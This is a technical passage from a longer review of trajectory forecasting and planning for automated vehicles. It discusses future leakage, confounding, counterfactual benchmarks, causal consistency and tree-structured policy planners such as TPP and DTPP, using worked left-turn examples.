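In the original model, ego states from after the forecast window account for 37% to 41% of the improvement, depending on the measure. Masking removes almost all of their contribution. This leak changes average error by less than a centimetre, but its effect varies widely between scenes, with a standard deviation of 4.4 centimetres for the 2–4 second segment, nine times the mean. Tang and colleagues expect the bias to matter mainly in highly interactive scenes, which are a small share of traffic.

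The test can miss leaks within a segment. An ego state at 1.9 seconds could influence the forecast for the first half second, and the improvement would count toward the Shapley value of the 0–2 second segment, where a large value looks legitimate. Causal consistency is a stricter requirement, under which two plans that match up to a given moment must produce identical forecasts up to that moment.

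The leak can't be detected from ordinary accuracy scores, and one of them improves with it. These scores cover the full six seconds, and lower is better.

| Model | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ego plan | 1.73 | 4.02 | 1.86 |
| Ego plan, original | 1.61 | 3.76 | 1.61 |
| Ego plan, latent prior masked | 1.61 | 3.72 | 1.77 |

Both versions with a plan cut minADE from 1.73 to 1.61 metres, so masking does not worsen it. Likelihood improves by 13.4% in the original but only 4.8% in the masked version, probably because the leaking channel changes the probabilities of the 25 behaviours, which affects likelihood but hardly affects the best of six samples. Choosing between the two by likelihood would favour the version that leaks, so Tang and colleagues propose that a benchmark first reject any model whose Shapley values for later segments exceed a small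 threshold, then compare accuracy only among the rest.

A larger dataset shows the same pattern. MotionLM, a forecaster from Waymo, moves interacting road users forward in half-second steps and lets each respond only to what the others have already done. Seff, Cera and colleagues (*MotionLM*, 2023) tested it on interacting pairs from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, conditioning on one agent's recorded trajectory. They ran it once in the normal way and once with a modification that leaked the whole trajectory from the start. Soft mAP, which rewards giving high probability to a forecast that turns out right, was 0.395 without conditioning, 0.410 with step-by-step conditioning and 0.427 with the leak. The corresponding minADE was 0.607, 0.600 and 0.590 metres. On both measures, more than half of the total improvement over the unconditioned forecasts came from the leak.

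Seff and colleagues attribute most of the extra accuracy to forecasts that make no sense as reactions to the plan. In their example, an automated car has stopped behind another car and is evaluating a plan to drive forward into the space the other car occupies. In recordings, when the car behind moves off, the car in front has nearly always moved off too. A model that reads the whole plan can therefore forecast that the car in front will leave, which makes the plan look safe. But the car behind moves because the car in front has left, so driving forward on that forecast would cause a rear-end collision.

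They name the conditional model of Tolstaya and colleagues as one that could make this mistake. That model reduced weighted ADE by 10%, and most of this gain also seemed to come from changing probabilities. Tolstaya and colleagues didn't test for leakage, so it is unknown how much of the gain reflects drivers reacting to the query car.

### Causes that both drivers respond to

Removing future leakage still leaves correlations that come from a hidden common cause, which statisticians call a confounder. Tolstaya and colleagues give an example in which two cars slow down in parallel lanes at an intersection. Knowing that one slowed improved the forecast for the other, although both were responding to a change in the traffic light. The researchers acknowledge that their model can't distinguish correlation from causation.

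Suppose there is a 30% chance that the light is about to change. If it changes, each driver brakes with probability 0.95, and if it doesn't, with probability 0.05. Neither driver pays any attention to the other. The probability that the neighbour brakes, given that the ego vehicle brakes, is then

(0.3 × 0.95² + 0.7 × 0.05²) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.2725 / 0.32 = 0.85

If a planner makes the ego vehicle brake, the probability that the neighbour brakes is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32, the same as if the planner did nothing. But a planner using the conditional forecast could predict that slowing the ego vehicle will slow the neighbouring car and open a gap to change lanes into.

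A forecaster that works step by step can make this mistake too. Suppose the ego driver in the recordings usually brakes half a second before the neighbour, perhaps because the ego driver is more alert. The neighbour's braking then follows the ego's in the training data, and the model learns that the first leads to the second. Seff and colleagues therefore claim only that MotionLM avoids correlations that run backwards in time, not that it learns causes.

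With w for the hidden cause, the two forecasts differ in a single term:

p(Y | H, x) = Σ_w p(Y | H, x, w) · p(w | H, x)

p(Y | H, do(x)) = Σ_w p(Y | H, x, w) · p(w | H)

Seeing a plan and carrying it out lead to the same prediction when the ego trajectory x carries no information about w beyond what the past H already contains. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, give this as the condition under which a model that conditions on an action also predicts the effect of taking it. In practice, the remedy is to include more of what drivers respond to in H. If the model receives the light's current colour and how long it has been green, the ego vehicle's braking adds less information about whether the light is about to change.

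Similarly, in Ortega and colleagues' prize example, conditioning and intervening give the same answer if the model's input includes which box holds the prize. Richer observations therefore reduce the error from conditioning. But Tolstaya and colleagues' network already received traffic-light information, and it still predicted the shared braking as if the query car had caused it. Some causes are also hard to record, such as a driver's gesture or an obstacle that both drivers can see but the ego vehicle's sensors can't detect.

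### One recorded future per scene

A recording can test a forecast only for the trajectory the ego vehicle actually drove, and Tang and colleagues point out that even this test is biased. The recorded ego driver was reacting to the traffic, so the outcomes follow the conditional distribution, and a model that learns that distribution will score better than one that learns the interventional distribution.

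In the left-turn example, a model that forecasts yielding with probability 0.9 when the ego vehicle goes and 0.1 when it waits has an average log loss of 0.47 bits on the recordings. A model that gives the correct interventional answer, 0.5 in both cases, has a log loss of 1 bit. A benchmark made of recordings would therefore rank the first model well above the second, even though the first model's forecasts are wrong for planning.

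Recordings can also hide the opposite fault, a model that ignores the plan. Feng and Ao (2026) note in *Driving World Models Move the Camera, Not the Scene* that if the ego vehicle's recorded plan is predictable from its past, a model can infer the plan from that past, ignore the plan it receives, and still have the same error on the recordings as a model that uses it. On KITTI, a set of recorded drives, past speed alone explains 90% of the variation in the ego vehicle's speed over the next 2.4 seconds. A model can therefore have a low error for the recorded trajectory whether it exaggerates the ego vehicle's influence or ignores it.

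Without confounding, learning from many drivers' different choices would be enough for plans that drivers often choose. It fails for rarer plans, and a planner tends to find those cases because searching for the candidate with the best forecast favours trajectories for which the model is too optimistic. Tang and colleagues recommend adding a detector for unfamiliar plans, so that the planner doesn't select them because of these errors, and including such plans in the benchmark.

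### Testing plans that nobody drove

Since mid-2026, several groups have published tests in which the ego vehicle departs from the recording. Most test world models, which are networks that forecast the whole scene or drive the other cars in a simulator, but trajectory forecasters face the same difficulty.

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) contains 2,636 scenes built from nuPlan in which the ego vehicle brakes, turns or changes lane where the recorded driver did not. The researchers chose trajectories that the other cars would have to respond to. A planning model proposed the trajectories, and the researchers filtered them by rules and then checked them by hand. When they replayed the other cars' recorded motion, the ego vehicle collided with at least one of them in 83% of scenes. They then had learned simulators drive the other cars without seeing the ego vehicle's future motion,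 and counted how many cars per scene were at fault in a collision with the ego vehicle.

The learned models did react, and the best of them had about 0.14 such collisions per scene, compared with 0.98 for replay. But a model's advantage in matching recordings mostly didn't carry over to this test. When the simulator drove every car, including the ego vehicle, a model called SMART had 0.0125 collisions per scene and an older one, MTR, had 0.0781. When the ego vehicle left the recorded path, they had 0.1419 and 0.1457, so SMART's sixfold advantage almost disappeared. Part of the rise comes from the test itself, because the researchers chose the ego trajectories to provoke conflicts. That explains the near tie less well, because both models faced the same trajectories.

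Collision counts measure whether a reaction is safe, not whether a real driver would have reacted that way. A simulator in which every other driver brakes early for the ego vehicle would score well, but a planner trained in it would learn to be too aggressive.

*CaFe* (Tung, Phoolari and colleagues, 2026) provides a second test, which checks directly for leakage in simulators where a user can give a car a written instruction, such as to cut in late ahead of another. The test runs a scene with the instructions, then again without them, replaying the instructed cars' exact motion and using the same random numbers. The traffic visible to the other cars is the same in both runs, so if any of them moves differently, information about the instruction reached it by some route other than visible motion.

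When all cars received the instruction text, 83% of nearby moving cars ended up more than half a metre from their earlier position after eight seconds. The share was 27% when each car received only its own instruction but had access to the others' planned, undriven motion, as it would with a whole-trajectory input. It was zero for the paper's own model, CaFe, which blocks that access. The realism scores were almost the same with access to the undriven plans (0.7628) and without it (0.7631), so the usual benchmark would not have revealed the difference.

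Zhang, Cui and colleagues obtained true outcomes for untried actions by running the same scene in the CARLA simulator under different ego trajectories. Their benchmark tests whether a model can work out what would have happened in one particular past episode, which Pearl distinguishes from predicting the effect of an action in general. This is a narrower question than the one a planner has to answer. If a car pulled out of a side street in the recording, it should still pull out in the version where the ego vehicle accelerates. The two world models they tested often lost such events because they received only the shared past and the new trajectory. The other cars follow fixed paths for the second or so that the benchmark covers, so it can't measure how they would react to the ego vehicle.

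Feng and Ao used existing recordings to find real outcomes for plans that were never driven. A car driving a road at half speed passes through the same positions later, so the recorded images and lidar scans from those positions show what it would see. When the plan's speed changed, the distance to the surroundings in five released world models changed by at most 23% of the true amount. The same measurement on real video gave 64% to 73%. The method works only for things that don't move, so it can show that a model ignores the plan but not how other drivers would respond to the plan.

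Two other tests alter the ego trajectory. *Do Occupancy World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) groups altered trajectories on 150 nuScenes scenes by how common they are in the training data, with 450 each of common, rare and unfamiliar ones, which addresses the worry about unusual plans. *ReactDrive* (2026) uses an estimated collision rate and human ratings of how other road users react in generated video. As with PiP's viewer test, the ratings measure whether a reaction looks natural, not whether it is accurate.

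None of these tests records how real drivers respond when the ego vehicle does something it would not otherwise have done. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) describes the general problem as a mismatch between prediction and intervention, and argues that any stronger causal claim needs its assumptions stated. For forecasts of other drivers, the main assumption is that the model's inputs include everything that influenced both the ego vehicle and the other car.

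### What other drivers can know in advance

One objection to this criticism is that drivers anticipate each other. A driver who sees a car indicate, slow down and edge towards the lane marking expects it to move over, and may make room before it does. So a forecast in which others respond before the manoeuvre begins could be realistic, and a model that excludes such responses would underestimate how easily the car can merge.

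But other drivers can see these cues before they respond. The indicator, the slowing and the edging over are part of either the observed past or the portion of the plan that the ego vehicle has already driven at that point in the forecast, so a model can use them without access to the rest of the plan. Tolstaya and colleagues' network, for example, receives each car's past indicator state. Tung and colleagues make the same distinction. Other vehicles may respond to a car slowing or lining up for a turn, but not to information that exists only in its instruction or its undriven plan.

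The CaFe experiments suggest that anticipating other cars' motion is useful and doesn't require a leak. In CaFe, each car forecasts the others from their visible motion alone and takes those forecasts into account. In the comparison version, cars respond to past motion but don't forecast each other. Neither version leaked. When an instructed car's motion was held fixed, the uninstructed car that had to respond to it collided with it in 5.8% of runs with forecasting and 9.8% without.

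The objection still partly holds when the other driver can see a cue that the predictor can't. Human drivers wave, make eye contact and turn their heads, but recordings of their trajectories contain none of this. Other drivers' early responses to those signals then look like responses to the future trajectory, and a model that reads the whole plan will reproduce them. Those predictions suit a self-driving car only if it gives the same signals, since other drivers may not respond the same way without them. If the car will switch on its indicator two seconds before it moves over, the plan given to the model needs to include the indicator at the step when it comes on, because a list of future positions doesn't contain it.

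## Why a whole-trajectory input does not fit step-by-step planning

A predictor that takes a full candidate trajectory needs a finished plan, which a planner often doesn't have. Planners commonly plan several seconds ahead, execute the first fraction of a second, then observe the traffic again and replan. In *Interactive multi-modal motion planning with Branch Model Predictive Control* (2021), for instance, the car executes only the first control input of each plan. The predictor would therefore condition on several seconds of motion that the car may never drive.

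Many planners also build each plan in pieces. They take a short segment of ego motion, forecast how other agents will respond, and attach several possible continuations. This produces a tree whose root is the present situation and whose nodes are segments, so each path from the root to a leaf is a complete candidate trajectory. Monte Carlo tree search adds nodes a few at a time and spends most of its computation on those with the best results so far. In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) used this search to find safe candidate trajectories and a learned score to pick the most human-like one, and they road-tested the planner for more than 500 miles around Las Vegas.

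The left turn can be represented as a small tree, again with invented numbers. In the first two seconds, the ego vehicle can edge into the junction or stay behind the line. In the next two seconds, it can turn or hold its position. The oncoming driver slows during the first two seconds 60% of the time if the ego vehicle edges forward and 5% of the time if it stays back.

### A plan that does not exist yet

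When a step-by-step planner evaluates edging forward for two seconds, it has not yet chosen whether to turn afterward. A predictor that requires four seconds of ego motion can't run until the last two are filled in. The planner could fill them with a default, such as holding position, but the forecast would then be conditioned on edging forward and holding, rather than on edging forward alone.

Engineers could instead train the predictor on plans of different lengths, so that it accepts only the first two seconds of a plan. But the forecast for those two seconds might then change when the planner extends the plan to four seconds.

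### One opening, two forecasts

Suppose recorded drivers who have edged forward go on to turn 95% of the time if the oncoming car slows and 5% of the time if it doesn't. A model that learns from these recordings and reads the whole plan will forecast

p(slows | edge, turn) = (0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.97

p(slows | edge, hold) = (0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.07

Both numbers describe the oncoming car during the first two seconds, when the two plans are identical, so the difference between them comes from future leakage. A tree search needs one forecast of the oncoming car at the node "edge forward", but the model supplies two, neither of which is the correct 60%, so the node has no single value.

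Averaging over the continuations would give the right answer. Recorded drivers who edge forward turn 59% of the time and hold 41%, so the average is 0.59 × 0.97 + 0.41 × 0.07 ≈ 0.6. But the planner would need those frequencies, and it would have to enumerate the continuations before it could evaluate the opening.

### What the ego vehicle will learn on the way

Edging forward has a cost of 1 because it leaves the car exposed in the junction. Holding during the second stage costs 5 for the delay. Turning in front of the other car costs 100 if that car has not slowed and nothing if it has. Using the correct probabilities, the expected costs of the four complete trajectories are as follows.

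| First two seconds | Next two seconds | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Edge forward | Turn | 1 + 0.4 × 100 = 41 |
| Edge forward | Hold | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Stay back | Turn | 0.95 × 100 = 95 |
| Stay back | Hold | 5 |

The best fixed trajectory is to stay back and hold. A human driver would instead edge forward, watch the other car, and then turn if it slows or hold if it doesn't. This option is missing from the table, and its expected cost is 1 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 3. It is a policy, a rule that picks the next action based on what has happened so far, so no list of fixed trajectories contains it.

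Replanning alone doesn't fix this, because the car stays behind the line in every cycle, as it does when a planner forecasts before it plans.

A leaking forecast causes the opposite error. With the 97% figure, edging forward and turning has an estimated cost of about 4.4, the lowest in the table, but carrying it out blindly has a cost of 41. Replanning helps more here because the planner will observe again before it turns, but it still chose its first move using a wrong cost.

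A plan that branches is usually subject to a constraint called non-anticipativity, which requires the ego vehicle to act the same way in two possible futures until it can tell them apart (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). If an oncoming car's braking only becomes visible after three seconds, a plan that branches on it after two relies on information the ego vehicle won't have yet. Branching too late makes the plan overcautious, because one sequence of actions has to be safe in every future for longer. Some planners fix the branching time in advance. *CoPlanner* (2025), for example, generates one short shared segment followed by several long-term branches.

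### One query per complete plan

A tree with three stages and four continuations at every node contains 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 complete plans. A whole-trajectory predictor forecasts all three stages separately for each plan, which makes 64 × 3 = 192 stage forecasts.

Many of these repeat the same work. The 64 plans have only four different first segments and 16 different two-segment beginnings. If plans with the same beginning share a forecast, the planner needs 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 stage forecasts. With b continuations per node and N stages, the two counts are

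separate queries: N · bᴺ

shared beginnings: b + b² + … + bᴺ = b(bᴺ − 1) / (b − 1)

Sharing cuts the number of forecasts by a factor of 2.3 in this tree and 6 in a tree with eight stages. The number still grows exponentially with depth, so sharing alone doesn't make deep trees practical. Sharing helps more by letting the planner score a beginning once and drop it if it looks bad. If the planner keeps only the two best nodes after each of the first two stages, it needs 4 + 8 + 8 = 20 forecasts.

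*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* describes the resulting trade-off, in which planning improves with more sampled ego motions but each one adds computation to conditioned prediction. Zheng and colleagues likewise identify the size of the tree as the main obstacle to running such planners on a car, and note that faster solvers raise the limit on tree size without removing it.

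A planner that scores a few dozen complete trajectories and picks one avoids most of these problems, because it has no tree nodes to evaluate and can run all the queries in parallel. It still can't plan to observe what other vehicles do before choosing its response.

### Tree Policy Planning

In *Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models*, Chen, Karkus and colleagues (2023) address these difficulties with Tree Policy Planning (TPP), a planner that uses forecasts from neural networks. TPP chooses a policy over a tree instead of a single trajectory. In their example, the ego vehicle is trying to pass a car in the next lane that might cut in. A planner looking for one trajectory that is safe whether or not the car cuts in won't pass. With TPP, the ego vehicle can move up alongside, wait to see whether the car cuts in, and then either brake or complete the pass.

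TPP builds two trees, one of which is an ego tree of the motions the car could make. From each node, a sampler picks end points, some from a fixed set of accelerations and steering angles and others along the lane centres. It connects each end point to the current state with two cubic polynomials, one for each ground coordinate, and drops any segment the car could not physically drive. If a node has too many continuations, the sampler discards some at random.

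The scenario tree contains what the other agents could do. Each node is a joint forecast for all nearby vehicles over one stage, and it splits into several possible continuations, each with a probability. Chen and colleagues used two stages with four outcomes at every split. Each path through the ego tree has its own scenario tree because the other agents' motion depends on the ego vehicle's.

#### Causal consistency

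Causal consistency, as Chen and colleagues define it, requires that if two ego trajectories are identical up to any stage i, the scenario trees forecast for them are also identical up to stage i. The forecasts of 97% and 7% for the same two seconds violate this requirement. Any model that encodes the whole ego trajectory at once generally violates it too.

They also state that the forecasts are causally consistent if the model is deterministic and produces them stage by stage. They omit the proof, but the argument is short. The first-stage forecast depends only on the observed past and the first ego segment, so plans that share that segment get the same first-stage forecast. Each later stage depends only on earlier forecasts and on ego segments up to that stage, so the forecasts stay the same for as long as the plans match.

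Determinism matters because a model that draws random numbers could predict, for the same ego segment, that another vehicle yields in one run and drives on in the next. For such models, Chen and colleagues require plans that begin the same way to share random seeds.

The definition applies at the boundaries between stages, so a model can satisfy it and still leak the ego vehicle's future motion within a stage. Chen and colleagues conditioned one of their predictors, AgentFormer, on the ego vehicle by removing the mask that hid the vehicle's future. The network can then use the ego position at the end of a stage to forecast the start of that stage. Shorter stages reduce how far ahead this leak can reach.

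Causal consistency also does not guarantee accuracy. A model that ignores the ego vehicle satisfies it, and so does one that mistakes a shared response to a traffic light for a reaction to the ego vehicle.

#### Working backwards through the tree

Let r be an ego segment, e a forecast outcome for the other agents in the same stage, and L(r, e) the cost of that combination, which covers collisions, lane keeping, progress and comfort. TPP computes V(r, e), the expected cost from this stage to the end of the plan. In the last stage, V is just L. In every earlier stage,

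V(r, e) = L(r, e) + min over r′ of Σ P(e′ | e, r) · V(r′, e′)

Here r′ runs over the ego segments that can follow r, and the sum runs over the outcomes e′ that the model forecasts for r′. The minimum is outside the sum because the ego vehicle must choose its next segment before it sees how the others respond. But it can choose a different r′ for each e it has already seen.

At the left turn, the calculation starts with the second stage. If the ego vehicle has edged forward and the other car has slowed, turning has a cost of 0 and holding has a cost of 5, so the value is the lower cost, 0. If the other car has not slowed, turning has a cost of 100 and holding has a cost of 5, so the value is 5. At the first stage, edging forward has an expected cost of 1 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 3, and staying back has an expected cost of 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 5 = 4.75. TPP therefore edges forward and can still either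 turn or hold at the second stage.

Chen and colleagues prove that this policy is optimal for the given trees, which contain only the segments that the sampler proposed and the outcomes that the predictor forecast. The proof requires the forecasts to be causally consistent. Otherwise, the outcome e would depend on segments the ego vehicle has not chosen yet, so V(r, e) would have no definite value. The proof also assumes that the ego vehicle can tell at the end of each stage which outcome has occurred.

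#### Training on plans that nobody drove

The predictor needs examples of different ego plans to learn how other road users respond to them. Chen and colleagues created these by adding noise from an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process to the recorded ego trajectory. This noise drifts randomly but tends to return towards zero, so the altered path wanders smoothly around the recorded one. No true reactions to the altered path were available, so they kept the recorded reactions as training targets, they say for lack of a better option. They also added a penalty for forecasts in which another car hits the ego vehicle on its altered path.

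The training targets are a weak substitute for real reactions. If the noise moves the ego vehicle three metres further forward, into the gap in front of a following car, the real driver of that car would probably have braked a little. The target still shows the driver keeping speed, because that is what happened when the gap was larger. Over many such examples, the model learns to predict the same behaviour for other vehicles whatever the ego vehicle does.

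The collision penalty works against this, but it doesn't contain any information about drivers either. It trains the model to predict that other cars will move out of the ego vehicle's way, whether or not real drivers would have had the time or inclination to do so. A planner that relies on these forecasts may rate an aggressive merge as safe because the penalty trained the model to predict that everyone else would avoid it. The noise does at least ensure that the network isn't trained only on plans that fit the recorded outcome perfectly.

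#### How much conditioning changed the driving

Chen and colleagues tested TPP in simulation on 100 nuScenes scenes. A learned traffic model drove the other cars, and they inserted extra vehicles near the ego vehicle to provoke interaction. The three predictors were the rasterised model, a network that reads an image of each car's surroundings; PredictionNet, which reads one image of the whole scene; and AgentFormer, a transformer. The table shows results for each with and without conditioning on the ego plan. Crash and off-road rates are shares of time steps. Coverage measures how widely the car's driving spread over the map, and higher is better.

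| Predictor | Conditioned? | Crash rate | Off-road rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasterised | yes | 0.46% | 0.60% | 164 |
| | no | 0.53% | 1.05% | 163 |
| PredictionNet | yes | 1.00% | 0.10% | 174 |
| | no | 0.63% | 0.71% | 151 |
| AgentFormer | yes | 0.97% | 0.20% | 174 |
| | no | 1.30% | 0.53% | 163 |

Conditioning raised coverage with all three predictors, though by only one point with the rasterised model. It lowered the crash rate with two of them and raised it with PredictionNet, which also had the largest gain in coverage. That would fit a car that drives more boldly because it expects others to make room. The paper gives no standard errors, and because the crash rate counts time steps, one long collision can change it noticeably. The evidence that conditioning helped the car make progress is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made the car safer.

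A second comparison kept the conditioned predictor but removed the policy. One baseline searched for a single trajectory that did well across all forecast outcomes. Its crash rates for the three predictors, in the order of the table, were 0.80%, 1.34% and 1.08%, compared with 0.46%, 1.02% and 0.97% for TPP. A baseline that avoided only the most likely outcome did worse than both, at 1.23%, 1.60% and 2.52%. Unlike conditioning, planning a policy reduced crashes with every predictor.

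More accurate forecasts did not reliably lead to fewer crashes. The rasterised model had the largest average displacement error, 0.67 metres against 0.25 for PredictionNet, and the lowest crash rate.

Stability from one planning cycle to the next seems to matter more. When Chen and colleagues used a version of AgentFormer that draws new random values at every call, its forecast errors were similar, but TPP's crash rate rose to 3.92%, compared with 1.40% and 1.04% for the two baselines with the same predictor. The researchers suspect that forecasts changed too much between cycles, and that TPP is affected most because it relies more on them. Causal consistency doesn't prevent this because it compares plans within a single cycle.

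Conditioning was expensive. The table gives the prediction time per planning cycle on one graphics card.

| Predictor | Conditioned | Not conditioned |
|---|---|---|
| Rasterised | 150 ms | 37 ms |
| PredictionNet | 5.00 s | 75 ms |
| AgentFormer | 2.60 s | 150 ms |

Sampling the ego tree took another 30 milliseconds and the backward calculation took 11. The code was unoptimised Python, and PredictionNet spent most of its five seconds redrawing its input images, which better engineering could make much faster. But Chen and colleagues' procedure still splits the ego tree into complete paths and generates a scenario tree for each one. Causal consistency allows paths that begin the same way to share predictions for that part, but the predictor has to be built to do this.

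### What DTPP changed

*DTPP* (Huang, Karkus and colleagues, 2023) uses an encoder that takes only the past tracks and the map as input, so it runs once per planning cycle rather than once per plan, as with early fusion. The decoder then takes the entire ego tree, up to 30 branches, as its query and forecasts the other agents' motion for every branch in a single pass.

A mask on the decoder's attention prevents the forecast for one branch from using information from another. Within a branch, it also prevents the forecast up to time t from using the ego vehicle's motion after t. Two plans that begin the same way therefore get the same forecast for that part. This holds at every time step, whereas TPP's definition requires it only at the end of each stage.

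Huang and colleagues timed a full planning cycle on one graphics card. It took 98 milliseconds with DTPP, 599 with a version that put the ego plan into the encoder, and 91 with a predictor that ignored the plan. DTPP's conditioning on the whole tree added only about 7 milliseconds.

The planner also prunes the tree. The first stage covers three seconds and has up to 30 ego segments, which differ in target speed and in the lane they follow. The planner keeps the best five and gives each six continuations covering the next five seconds. That makes at most 60 segments, compared with 210 if it extended all 30. Pruning cut the cycle time from 200 to 98 milliseconds.

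Dropping nodes after three seconds is safe only if their cost at that point helps predict how the plan will turn out. TPP used a hand-written cost function, while DTPP learns its cost function from human driving by inverse reinforcement learning. This function combines four measures of the ego vehicle's motion, a term for closeness to other agents, and five interaction features that the network learns, with weights that depend on the scene.

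In their experiments on nuPlan, where scores run from 0 to 1, pruning lowered the closed-loop score with reactive traffic from 0.77 to 0.32 for TPP's planner with a fixed cost function. With the learned cost function, the score was 0.89 without pruning and 0.90 with it. The two-stage tree also scored higher than a planner that chose a single eight-second trajectory, which scored 0.76 despite its smaller forecast error. Some of that advantage may come from having more varied plans, because a two-stage plan can change its target speed after three seconds.

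To deal with missing reactions, DTPP compares the recording only with the branch closest to what the ego driver did, whereas TPP invents plans and reuses the recorded outcome for them. DTPP's approach avoids false targets, but the other branches have no recorded reactions to learn from and receive a training signal only through the cost function. DTPP trains this function together with the predictor so that the human's plan gets the lowest cost. The predictor can satisfy that objective by forecasting trouble for every plan the human didn't choose, whether or not trouble would have followed.

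TPP forecasts several outcomes for each ego segment, and its policy can respond to whichever one occurs. DTPP gained speed but lost this ability, because it forecasts only one outcome per ego branch. Huang and colleagues list probabilistic forecasts with several outcomes as future work. At the left turn, DTPP would have to predict a single response to the ego car edging forward, even though the other driver slows only 60% of the time. With one predicted response, the best policy is just the best path through the tree. The car can still switch paths when it replans, but the plan puts no value on learning what the other driver will do.

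### Planning a policy without a tree

In *Contingencies from Observations*, Rhinehart and colleagues had already planned policies without listing segments. Their planner searches over PRECOG-style latent values, which set how the ego vehicle responds to the others without fixing its path. The plans covered eight seconds in 30 steps, with two latent values per step, so the planner searches over 60 numbers. This count grows linearly with the horizon, whereas a tree grows exponentially.

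The plan can react at every step, so nobody has to choose a branching time. Future leakage can't occur either, because the model computes each agent's next position only from earlier positions.

Rhinehart and colleagues also compare the value of planning this way with three alternatives. The planners differ in whether their own later actions can depend on what the others do, and in whether their forecasts of the others depend on the ego vehicle. The left turn shows the effect of each difference. If half of recorded drivers edge forward, a forecast that ignores the ego vehicle puts the chance of slowing at 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.325, whatever the ego vehicle does.

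| Can the plan react? | Do the forecast drivers react? | First move | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | stay back | 5 |
| no | yes | stay back | 5 |
| yes | no | stay back | 4.75 |
| yes | yes | edge forward | 3 |

In this example, a large gain requires both a forecast conditioned on the ego vehicle and a plan that can react. Conditioning the forecast gains nothing while the plan is a fixed trajectory. A plan that can react gains only a little if the forecast treats edging forward as having no effect on other traffic, because the planner then has no reason to edge forward.

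In general, a planner with both properties does at least as well as the other three. One reason is that seeing an outcome before choosing lets a planner pick the best action for each outcome instead of one action for all of them. The other is that a planner with the right model of how others react can't do worse than one that leaves the reaction out. But if the model overstates how often drivers make room, the planner that relies on it may do worse than one that ignores its own influence.

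Fixing latent values limits which policies the planner can express. Rhinehart and colleagues analyse a simplified case with discrete actions, where a latent value selects an action by rank, either the most likely or the second most likely in whatever situation arises. Suppose the ego vehicle has edged forward, and the most likely action is to turn if the other car slows and to hold if it doesn't. Rank one gives this policy, and rank two gives its reverse. Neither gives "turn regardless" or "hold regardless", which would need different ranks in the two situations. With two steps and two actions per step, the planner can express four of the eight possible policies. The missing ones matter little if human drivers usually respond sensibly, because the sensible response is then the most likely one. For continuous positions, the researchers only conjecture that good policies remain available.

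In their comparison of policy planners, Chen and colleagues mark the method as lacking multi-stage reasoning, although it can react at every step. They seem to object to the form of the plan. An engineer can inspect and adjust the forecast and cost at each node of a tree, but a list of 60 latent values has no explicit nodes. Chen and colleagues describe such a planner as hard to interpret and tune.

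## Forecasting one time step at a time

A forecaster that moves all agents forward together in short time steps doesn't need a finished plan for the ego vehicle. The planner sets the ego vehicle's next step, the network forecasts everyone else's next step from what has happened so far, and the cycle repeats until the end of the horizon. ESP, the forecaster inside PRECOG, worked this way. Later models have kept its structure but changed how they represent a step.

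Let hₜ stand for everything that has happened before step t: the observations H, plus the steps that all agents have taken in the rollout so far. With xₜ for the ego vehicle's step and yₜⁿ for agent n's, the probability of a whole scene is

p(x, y | H) = Πₜ [ p(xₜ | hₜ) · Πₙ p(yₜⁿ | hₜ) ]

Within a step, the agents move independently, so none can respond to another's move until the next step. Seff and colleagues justify MotionLM's half-second steps by noting that a driver generally needs at least 500 milliseconds to release the accelerator when the car ahead brakes. But a car at 14 metres per second covers 7 metres in that time, and two cars can move into the same gap before either can respond.

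### Overwriting the ego vehicle's steps

A model trained on recordings forecasts the ego vehicle like any other car. To find out how the other cars would respond to a candidate trajectory, a planner has to replace the ego vehicle's forecast steps with the steps of that trajectory.

Distelzweig and colleagues do this in INTERACT with an existing traffic model, *SMART*. To build it, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) cut recorded tracks into half-second pieces and clustered them into a fixed vocabulary of typical moves, called tokens. A transformer predicts each road user's next token from everyone's earlier tokens and the map, much as a language model predicts the next word. INTERACT converts the ego vehicle's candidate trajectory into tokens from the same vocabulary. After each step, it replaces the token SMART sampled for the ego vehicle with the candidate's. SMART needs no retraining or extra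 input for the plan.

The ego vehicle's moves are now certain, so the factors p(xₜ | hₜ) drop out of the product:

p(y | H, do(x)) = Πₜ Πₙ p(yₜⁿ | hₜ)

This is the model's interventional forecast. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka got the same product by deleting every arrow into an ego state. The forecasts are also causally consistent if plans that begin the same way share random draws.

### The weight that conditioning would add

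Conditioning on the trajectory, in the sense of having observed it, would keep the factors that the substitution removes:

p(y | H, x) = p(y | H, do(x)) · weight(y) / p(x | H), where weight(y) = Πₜ p(xₜ | hₜ)

The weight is the probability the model gave to the ego vehicle's steps, given how the others were moving in that rollout. To estimate the conditional forecast, a planner would run many rollouts with the ego steps forced and count each in proportion to its weight. *Cutset Sampling with Likelihood Weighting* (2012) describes this method for Bayesian networks. The method fixes the observed variables, samples the others in causal order, and multiplies the weight by the probability of each observed value given its direct causes.

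The left turn shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose again that an oncoming driver slows 60% of the time when the ego vehicle edges forward, and that recorded drivers then turn 95% of the time if the oncoming car has slowed and 5% if it hasn't. In ten rollouts of "edge forward, then turn", the oncoming car would typically slow in six.

| | Rollouts | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
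| Other car slows | 6 | 0.95 | 5.7 |
| Other car keeps going | 4 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The probability of edging forward is the same in all ten rollouts, so it cancels. The chance of slowing is 60% if the rollouts count equally and 5.7 / 5.9 = 97% if they are weighted. The weighted figure is the same misleading one that a whole-trajectory model learns from these recordings.

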